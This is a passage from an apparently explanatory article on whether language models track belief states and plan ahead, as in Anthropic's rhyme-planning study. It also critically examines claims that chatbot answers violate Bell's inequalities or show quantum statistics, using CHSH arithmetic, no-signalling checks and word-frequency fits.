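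In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out a problem with Mess3. Its belief states and its next-letter probabilities determine each other through a linear formula. The network has to produce the next-letter probabilities anyway, so a linear map can't show whether it also tracks the hidden states.

### A qubit without quantum hardware

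The "quantum" part of the study concerns a second process, the Bloch Walk, which produces the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. A single qubit would be enough to generate it. An experimenter would measure the qubit repeatedly in a way that only partly disturbs it, and each result would be one token. To predict the next token, an observer can track the qubit's density matrix, the table whose extra entries are the interference terms. With the researchers' settings, the first few updates are as follows.

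| Tokens so far | Diagonal entries | Each interference term | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0.64, 0.36 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 0, 2 | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.232 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.231 |

The first and third rows have the same diagonal entries but give different predictions because their interference terms differ. An observer who kept only the diagonal entries would miss this difference. Describing the process exactly with ordinary hidden states, like those of Mess3, would require infinitely many of them.

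The trained networks' activations again mapped linearly to the right answer, this time the density matrix. They matched it better than they matched the belief states of an ordinary approximation that remembers only the last three tokens. But the density matrix has only two numbers to match, which is easier than matching the approximation's 64 states. The comparison with untrained networks is more convincing, because their activations matched the same two numbers poorly.

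"Quantum" here describes the mathematics. The networks ran on ordinary processors and were trained on ordinary lists of tokens, which the researchers generated from a formula they chose because it has no simpler exact description. The density matrix amounts to two numbers that change by a fixed rule each time a token arrives, so anyone can update it with a pocket calculator. Those numbers don't describe any qubit in the computer or assign amplitudes to the replies a chatbot might give.

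The objection to Mess3 also applies to the Bloch Walk. The interference term equals the probability of a 2 minus the probability of a 3, divided by 0.275, and the same calculation with 0 and 1 gives the diagonal entries. A network that predicts this process well must therefore have the contents of the density matrix in its output, whether or not it represents anything like a qubit.

A third process, FRDN, which a three-level quantum system can generate, provides a better test. It has only two tokens, so one number is enough to give its next-token probabilities, but describing its belief state takes three. The networks' activations mapped to these belief states too, so they contained information about the future beyond the next token.

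The researchers' last example, the Moon process, makes it hard to take the word "quantum" literally. Neither a finite quantum system nor a finite set of ordinary hidden states can generate it exactly, but it has a compact description in a more general mathematical framework that physicists devised to explore what might lie beyond quantum theory. The networks learned that description too. If learning a quantum description made a network quantum, learning this one would make it a kind of physical system that isn't known to exist.

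A simpler explanation is that activations can take almost any value on a continuous scale, so a network can approximate any compact set of numbers that helps it predict. Riechers and colleagues give much the same explanation and add that their results don't make neural networks a substitute for quantum computers. Their scheme needs up to 4 numbers to describe one qubit and about a million to describe 10. They estimate that imitating a quantum computer large enough to break common encryption would take more artificial neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe.

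### Belief states in larger models

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six open language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences generated by hidden-state processes, using at most three different letters (F, Q and V). They didn't train the models on these processes, so a model had to work out the process while reading. Its predictions usually stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 letters.

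The researchers then fitted linear maps on some positions late in each sequence and tested them on others. Across 40 processes, the best layers accounted for 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief states. Two of the four families of processes had only two letters, so a single number was enough to specify their next-letter probabilities. In both, the activations contained more information about the hidden states than that number did.

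The researchers also replaced the part of the activations that encoded one belief state with the part that would encode another, and the model's prediction shifted to match the new state. Inserting an unrelated belief state did not produce this shift. But every belief state includes a next-letter prediction, and that prediction alone might have caused the shift. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief state affects what the model writes later.

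Streams of three letters are also very different from conversation. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) notes that networks can represent belief states without necessarily doing so for real language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for belief states in large pre-trained models. Because several features can look like a mixture when each just covers a different range of one property, it also tests whether the features help predict the text and whether changing them changes the output. Only one group of features passed both tests. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds broadly similar orderly patterns, but only for numerical data.

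### Rhyme words chosen in advance

One of the clearest cases of several candidate words appearing together in a commercial chatbot comes from poetry. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet. The first line describes someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme.

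Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active together at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" feature helped produce the comparison in the middle of the line, and suppressing that feature changed the wording to suit "habit". So the network had two candidates for the ending, but the evidence doesn't show that it was composing two lines, or how the strengths of the two features relate to the probabilities of the two words.

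Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce errors. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. A later study, *What's the plan?* (2026), used simpler methods on many models. It looked for signs of a rhyme family, such as words ending in "-ight", at the end of the first line, and found that changing the activations could change the rhyme. A network that represents such a family leaves "night", "light" and "bright" all possible, but it may not represent each word.

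In twenty questions, too, a chatbot's activations may already favour an object that it hasn't named. But every regeneration from the end of the carrot line would start with the same two candidates, so having them makes some outcomes more likely without fixing which one occurs.

### Keeping odds and following paths

The results for latent reasoning and for belief states are compatible because the uncertainty enters in different places. In the Mess3 experiments, the network always receives a definite letter, and only the state behind it is uncertain. Tracking that state improves the network's predictions, so training reinforces it. With Soft Thinking, the input itself is uncertain. To treat an even blend of "storm" and "harbour" as a mixture, the network would have to output the average of its predictions for the two words, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to do this because the inputs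 are never blended.

Solving the puzzle about Rex also takes more work than tracking the Mess3 belief state. The belief state takes two independent numbers and one fixed rule to update them. In the puzzle, the solver has to look up different facts for "wug" and "zug", take a further step from each, and keep the results apart.

Tracking the odds of several possibilities differs partly in degree from following several paths at once. Even the Mess3 update does a small calculation for each hidden state, and a network could in principle do a larger one for each of several characters. So far, there is much better evidence that networks track odds than that they follow several paths at once.

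### What this leaves open about characters

None of these experiments involved characters. If a network represents an unidentified speaker the way it represents the hidden state of Mess3, its activations at the cabin door would encode probabilities of about 0.6 for the doctor and 0.4 for the pirate. The mixture of characters would then exist inside the network, which the output alone can't establish. That wouldn't mean the network was separately working out what each character would do, because a belief state could include the pirate's probability without any of his plans or lines.

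The map of roles in *The Assistant Axis* shows how a network arranges the roles, not what probability the network assigns to each one, so it doesn't give these odds either. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* makes the same distinction for hidden variables in general.

The work on belief states does suggest a way to test whether a network represents the odds. An experimenter could write many versions of the ship story, some pointing to a doctor and some to a pirate, that all reach the words "The figure in the doorway cleared his". The next word is almost certainly "throat" in every version, so the next-token probabilities would contain very little information about the speaker. If a linear map fitted to some of the stories could still recover the odds from the activations at "his" in the others, the network would be recording something about the speaker for later use.

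The experimenter could then change the recorded odds and see whether the figure says "Arr" more often once he speaks. A positive result would show that the odds influence the dialogue. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the network could work out the speaker again from the original story, which would still be in the context. Similarly, when Balcells and colleagues changed belief states in the early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction.

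## Claims that chatbot answers violate Bell's inequalities

Riechers and colleagues chose the Bloch Walk because quantum mathematics describes it compactly. Some researchers claim that ordinary language has quantum structure too. Their field, quantum cognition, uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model how people judge things and combine ideas, usually without claiming that brains are quantum devices. A few have tested chatbots and report that the answers violate Bell's inequalities, the limits that physicists use to rule out many classical explanations.

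### Two players who cannot confer

The chatbot tests use a Bell inequality called CHSH, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. It works like a game for two players, Alice and Bob, who sit in separate rooms. A referee asks Alice question a or a′ and Bob question b or b′. Each player answers +1 or −1 without knowing which question the other received.

After many rounds, the referee multiplies the two answers in each round and averages the products for each pair of questions. The average for a and b, written E(a,b), is 1 if the answers always match and −1 if they always differ. The referee then calculates

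S = E(a,b) + E(a,b′) + E(a′,b) − E(a′,b′)

Suppose the players agree beforehand on a list with an answer to every question. If each letter also stands for the answer to that question, the list contributes

a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

If Bob's two answers are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Every list therefore gives 2 or −2, and a random choice of lists gives an average from −2 to 2. Tossing coins in the rooms doesn't widen this range, because the players could have tossed them earlier and written down the results.

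Entangled photons can give a value of S above the classical limit of 2. Alice and Bob each receive one photon of a pair and test it with a polarizing filter, counting +1 if it passes and −1 if it doesn't. For a suitable pair, E is the cosine of twice the angle between the filters. With angles of 22.5 degrees for three pairs of settings and 67.5 degrees for the fourth, the averages are 0.707 three times and −0.707 once, so S is about 2.83, the highest value quantum theory allows for two separate players. The arithmetic limit is 4, since each average lies between −1 and 1.

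### The Animal Acts

In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2026), Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues played a version of this game with ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They posted a preprint in November 2025, and the journal *Entropy* published the paper in June 2026.

The tests use the phrase "The Animal Acts", where "acts" means making a sound. There are two pairs of animals (horse or bear, and tiger or cat) and two pairs of sounds (growls or whinnies, and snorts or meows). Each of the four tests combines one pair of animals with one pair of sounds, and the chatbot chooses the best example of "The Animal Acts" from the four resulting phrases, such as "The Horse Growls" or "The Bear Whinnies". Horse, tiger, growls and snorts count as +1, and the alternatives as −1. The minus sign in S goes with the test that combines horse or bear with growls or whinnies.

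The researchers first gave each chatbot the four tests in a single conversation. ChatGPT chose "The Horse Whinnies", "The Horse Snorts", "The Tiger Growls" and "The Cat Meows". The products are −1, 1, 1 and 1, so S is 4. Gemini's answers also gave an S of 4.

The researchers then collected 81 sets of answers from each chatbot, to match an earlier experiment with 81 people. They put all four tests in one prompt and told the chatbot to complete them ten times, disregarding its earlier answers each time. They used the prompt eight times and asked for an eleventh set the last time. In an exploratory version of the prompt they encouraged imagination, and in a neutral version they only asked for good examples.

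| Subject | S |
|---|---|
| 81 people | 2.42 |
| ChatGPT, one conversation | 4 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 4 |
| ChatGPT, exploratory prompt | 2.25 |
| ChatGPT, neutral prompt | 3.09 |
| Gemini, exploratory prompt | 2.12 |
| Gemini, neutral prompt | 4 |

The 81 sets are not independent trials, because they came in eight replies and the model's earlier answers were in the context when it wrote the later ones. The published table also seems to contain a misprint. It lists "The Cat Whinnies" as 22% of the answers in one test, which would make S about 3.53. The reported value of 3.09 follows if those answers were "The Cat Growls", which the model is also more likely to have chosen.

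Aerts and colleagues conclude that the answers require a non-classical model of probability. They also describe the code that chatbots acquire in training as "structurally quantum and not classical".

### A short program that scores 4

Suppose a program receives both questions in the CHSH game. It answers +1 to both, unless the questions are a′ and b′, when it answers +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. Three pairs of questions always get matching answers and the fourth gets opposite ones, so S = 1 + 1 + 1 − (−1) = 4.

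The program exceeds the limit of 2 because Bob's answer depends on Alice's question, which the rules of the game forbid. A chatbot that chooses a complete phrase also receives both halves of the question. ChatGPT's four choices in the conversation require only information about which animals make which sounds.

Sienicki (2026) argued in a comment on the preprint that a CHSH calculation on prompts is not by itself a Bell test. The preprint had described its CHSH value of 4 as "much stronger entanglement". Sienicki pointed out that entanglement cannot produce this value, because it is above the quantum limit.

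### Whether one answer depends on the other question

One easy check for such dependence is whether Alice's share of +1 answers changes with Bob's question. If she doesn't know his question, her share should stay the same. Physicists call this condition no-signalling, because if it failed, Bob's referee could send Alice's referee a message through the choice of question. *Probabilistic Contextuality in EPR/Bohm-type Systems with Signaling Allowed* (2014) calls it marginal selectivity. If data satisfy the condition but still violate the inequality, the paper calls them contextual.

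The published data for "The Animal Acts" violate the no-signalling condition, which entangled photons satisfy because each photon passes its filter half the time whichever way the other filter points.

| Answer | Choice offered for the other word | People | ChatGPT, exploratory | ChatGPT, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, not bear | growls or whinnies | 68% | 54% | 53% |
| Horse, not bear | snorts or meows | 62% | 67% | 84% |
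| Tiger, not cat | growls or whinnies | 86% | 62% | 78% |
| Tiger, not cat | snorts or meows | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| Growls, not whinnies | horse or bear | 31% | 48% | 54% |
| Growls, not whinnies | tiger or cat | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Snorts, not meows | horse or bear | 89% | 95% | 100% |
| Snorts, not meows | tiger or cat | 25% | 19% | 4% |

(The last column corrects the apparent misprint. As printed, the second figure for growls would be 78%.)

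With the neutral prompt, ChatGPT preferred the tiger 78% of the time when the sounds were growls and whinnies, but only 4% of the time when they were snorts and meows. The obvious reason is that "meows" suggests a cat. The human answers show the same effect.

This influence could account for any possible value of S. If a player's answer changes with the other player's question, one product changes sign, which can raise S by at most 2 in that round. If the differences between the paired percentages, written as fractions, add up to D, direct influence can therefore account for values of S up to 2 + 2D. For the neutral prompt, D = 0.31 + 0.74 + 0.46 + 0.96 = 2.47, which gives a limit of about 6.9. The limit is about 5.8 for the exploratory prompt and for the human answers. All three limits are above 4, the largest possible value of S.

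Passing the no-signalling check would not be enough either. The short program could toss a coin to choose Alice's answer, then make Bob's answer match it or differ as before. Each player would then answer +1 half the time whatever the other's question was, and S would still be 4. *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* (2024) similarly makes its example sentences satisfy no-signalling by treating the two possible answers as interchangeable. This step evens out each side's answers without removing any influence between them, and the paper acknowledges that psychologists have criticised it in their own field.

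*Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (2024) handles the problem more carefully. It searches on a large scale for contextuality in probabilities from BERT, an older language model, and uses an inequality designed for noisy data. But BERT also processes both words together, so even a clear violation could come from the same kind of calculation that the coin-tossing program performs.

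### What Aerts and colleagues mean by entanglement

Aerts and colleagues answer the no-signalling objection by distinguishing physical location from context of meaning. The no-signalling condition matters in a laboratory because the detectors are far apart. In language, they argue, the interesting fact is that words behave differently in combination than they do alone. They call this entanglement, following the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who used the term for wholes whose parts have no fully independent existence. They do not claim that ChatGPT runs on quantum hardware or that its words influence each other across space.

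The mathematical claim comes from Itamar Pitowsky, who connected Bell's inequalities with older work by George Boole. If the inequality fails, no single classical probability distribution can cover all four questions at once. This is correct for the data. A model in which each subject has a fixed favourite from each pair of animals and each pair of sounds cannot reproduce the results. Anybody who studied the animals and sounds separately and then combined the results would predict the wrong phrases.

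Ordinary probability can still describe these data. The choice between tiger and cat when the sounds are growls and whinnies need not be the same variable as the choice between them when the sounds are snorts and meows. If we treat them as two variables, a list of 16 probabilities, four for each test, describes the data exactly. Physicists have a good reason to treat a detector's result as the same variable whatever happens at a distant detector, but that reason doesn't apply to two words in one phrase.

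Quantum theory also cannot produce scores of 3.09 or 4 if the animal and the sound are separate measurements on two parts of a system. Aerts and colleagues note that one can model data of this kind with measurements on the whole phrase that don't divide into a part for each word. But for any quantum state and any four probabilities that sum to 1, some measurement gives exactly those probabilities. Since a modeler can choose a different measurement for each test, the model would fit four tables of random probabilities equally well.

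### Separate copies of a chatbot

Another group's design is closer to a real Bell test. Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) reported average values between 1.2 and 2.8 for several models in *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*. Their larger follow-up, *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (2026), covered 32 models and about 32,700 trials.

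The researchers gave a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", to separate copies of a model that shared no state. Each copy also received a persona, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver, which took the place of the question in the CHSH game. A second model call classified each interpretation under one of the word's two most common meanings. The researchers varied the words, their order and the sampling settings, and ran ten trials for each combination. Of 1,621 usable combinations, 577 (35.6%) gave a value above 2, and the highest value was 4.0.

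Agostino and colleagues conclude that a word has no meaning until somebody interprets it. They also argue that assigning fixed meanings to a model's internal parts can never fully explain how the model interprets text.

But copies that share nothing and see only their own questions are in the same position as Alice and Bob in their separate rooms. They are ordinary programs, so the argument about lists applies to them, and their long-run average cannot exceed 2. Any higher value must come from chance, from information that passed between the copies or entered at the classification step, or from the way the researchers calculated S.

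Chance could explain much of the result. Suppose Bob always answers +1, and so does Alice when asked a, but she tosses a coin when asked a′. In the long run, S is exactly 2. If an experimenter estimates each average from its own ten trials, however, the two averages that involve the coin seldom cancel exactly. S then comes out above 2 about 41% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The published standard deviations for individual models range from 0.22 to 0.64, and every model's results cluster near 2. (If the experimenter used the same four answers for all the products in a round, S could never exceed 2, even by chance.)

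With ten trials, this kind of chance would almost never produce a value of 4. Agostino and colleagues suggest that the extreme values, which came mainly from smaller models, may reflect overfitting. They also say that the quantum limit of 2.83 does not apply to the kind of contextuality they measured. If so, their results are even less specific to quantum theory.

The prompt in this experiment assigns each copy a persona before it answers, much as a physicist sets the angle of a filter before a photon arrives, so the personas are not characters in superposition. The uncertainty is about what "bat" means. The animal tests have no alternative speakers.

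### Word counts and photons

Aerts and colleagues also claim to find quantum statistics in stories that chatbots write. Photons belong to a class of particles called bosons, which are indistinguishable and tend to gather in the same state. A formula called the Bose–Einstein distribution gives the number of bosons to expect at each energy:

N(E) = 1 / (A e^(E/B) − 1)

The researchers asked Gemini for a Winnie-the-Pooh story and ranked its 822 different words by frequency. They gave the most common word an energy of 0, the next an energy of 1, and each rarer word a higher energy. They calculated A and B from the total number of words, 2,861, and the total energy. They set a third number, which controls the spacing of the energies, to 0.8 because that gave the best fit. For comparison, they also fitted the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which describes classical particles.

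| Word | Energy | Count in the story | Bose–Einstein | Maxwell–Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 132 | 185 | 23 |
| the | 1 | 98 | 103 | 23 |
| and | 2.4 | 58 | 64 | 22 |
| meaning | 24 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

The Bose–Einstein formula clearly fits better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann curve, although it overestimates the count of the most common word by 40%. The Maxwell–Boltzmann curve is a weak comparison because it falls exponentially and word counts don't. The energies are also just relabeled word ranks. Sienicki shows that at low energies the Bose–Einstein formula is nearly the same as the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a standard description of word frequencies that has nothing to do with bosons. With the values of A and B that the table implies, the formula becomes roughly 1 / (0.0054 + 0.0043E), which still predicts 103 for "the" and about 9 for "meaning".

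The published paper argues that the Bose–Einstein account explains what the older Zipf–Mandelbrot law only describes. In this account, meaning draws words together as quantum coherence draws bosons together. But shuffling the story's 2,861 words into nonsense would leave every word's count and the fit unchanged, so the counts alone cannot show that meaning is responsible.

### Meanings with a phase

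Other researchers use quantum mathematics without relying on Bell tests alone. In *Language Has Two Parameters*, Robbins (2026) proposes that each meaning in a person's mind has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines whether it reinforces or cancels other meanings. The main example is a rude line from *The Terminator* that two friends who both know the film can use as an affectionate greeting. Robbins argues that the insult remains fully active in the greeting, but its contribution has changed sign.

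For two meanings that contribute equally to an interpretation, the model gives that interpretation the probability

P = ½(a₁² + a₂² + 2a₁a₂ cos Δθ)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the amplitudes and Δθ is their phase difference. If both meanings have the same strength, a mixture gives ½, but the quantum formula can give anything from 0 to 1, depending on Δθ. This is because its last term is an interference term like the photon's.

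Robbins explicitly makes no claim about physics and grants that "a rich enough classical system could reproduce the behavior". Such a system would need variables that can be positive or negative, and rules under which the order of events matters. Ordinary computers can provide both. The remaining design claim is that language models need a dedicated place to store how one person's meanings relate to one another, because training on text from many people averages those relations away.

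In *Phase-Associative Memory*, Vishwakarma and Agostino (2026) built a language model from complex numbers, each stored as two ordinary numbers, and they cite the Bell tests on chatbots as a reason for doing so. When the model looks up earlier tokens, the strength of each match depends on the phases of these numbers, so a stored association can add to the result or subtract from it.

Vishwakarma and Agostino compared a model built from complex numbers with a similar one built from ordinary numbers, at five sizes from 5 million to 100 million parameters. The complex version made worse predictions at every size but improved faster as it grew. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of parameters reduced its error measure by about 10%, compared with 8% for the other model. They suggest that much larger complex versions might match today's leading models with a tenth of the parameters,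 but the trend would have to continue far beyond the sizes they tested.

If a language model that uses complex numbers worked well, that would show that complex numbers are an efficient way to store information about text. Engineers already use them for sound and radio signals without concluding that those signals are quantum. The model's final scores for the next token are real numbers, so its possible replies don't have amplitudes that could cancel.

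### The order of questions, and a prediction that could fail

Quantum cognition also draws on order effects. People may answer two survey questions differently if the order changes, and quantum theory can describe this naturally because one measurement can change the state before the next. Agostino and colleagues found that swapping two ambiguous words changed how models interpreted them, and they regard this as consistent with quantum measurements whose order matters.

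A chatbot's answers can depend on the order of the questions for a simpler reason, which is that each answer becomes part of the context for the next. Suppose that when asked first about "bat", it chooses the animal with probability 0.6. When asked first about "bank", it chooses the riverbank half the time and the financial kind otherwise. It then chooses the animal with probability 0.9 after "riverbank" and 0.5 after the financial kind, so the overall probability of the animal is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Asking about "bank" first raises the probability by 0.1, and the calculation uses only ordinary probabilities.

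An order effect alone therefore can't favour a quantum model, but its exact pattern might. A standard quantum model predicts that the share of people who give the same answer to two yes-or-no questions will not depend on the order of the questions. If 50% say yes to both and 20% say no to both, and reversing the order lowers the yes figure to 40%, the no figure must rise to 30%. Psychologists call this the QQ equality. According to Robbins, it held across about seventy national surveys, with no adjustable numbers in the prediction.

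Classical models can be built to obey the equality, but they don't have to, so a violation would have counted against the quantum model but not against classical models in general. Researchers could run the same test on a chatbot by reading its probabilities for each pair of answers in both orders. To do better than a classical model, a quantum one would have to predict results for new questions more accurately, with no more adjustable numbers. Robbins's theory can't yet be tested this way because it concerns the order in which people encounter books and films, which the QQ equality doesn't cover. Robbins calls the theory incomplete until somebody derives a similar constraint.

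Sienicki says a more convincing Bell test would need, among other things, isolated copies of the model, questions chosen at random by an outside source, and estimates of the error in S. Ordinary chatbots tested this way should keep S within the limit of 2, apart from chance variation, so Bell tests are a poor way to look for evidence of a quantum model of meaning. Even a model that predicted order effects perfectly would describe answers to questions, not which character is speaking.
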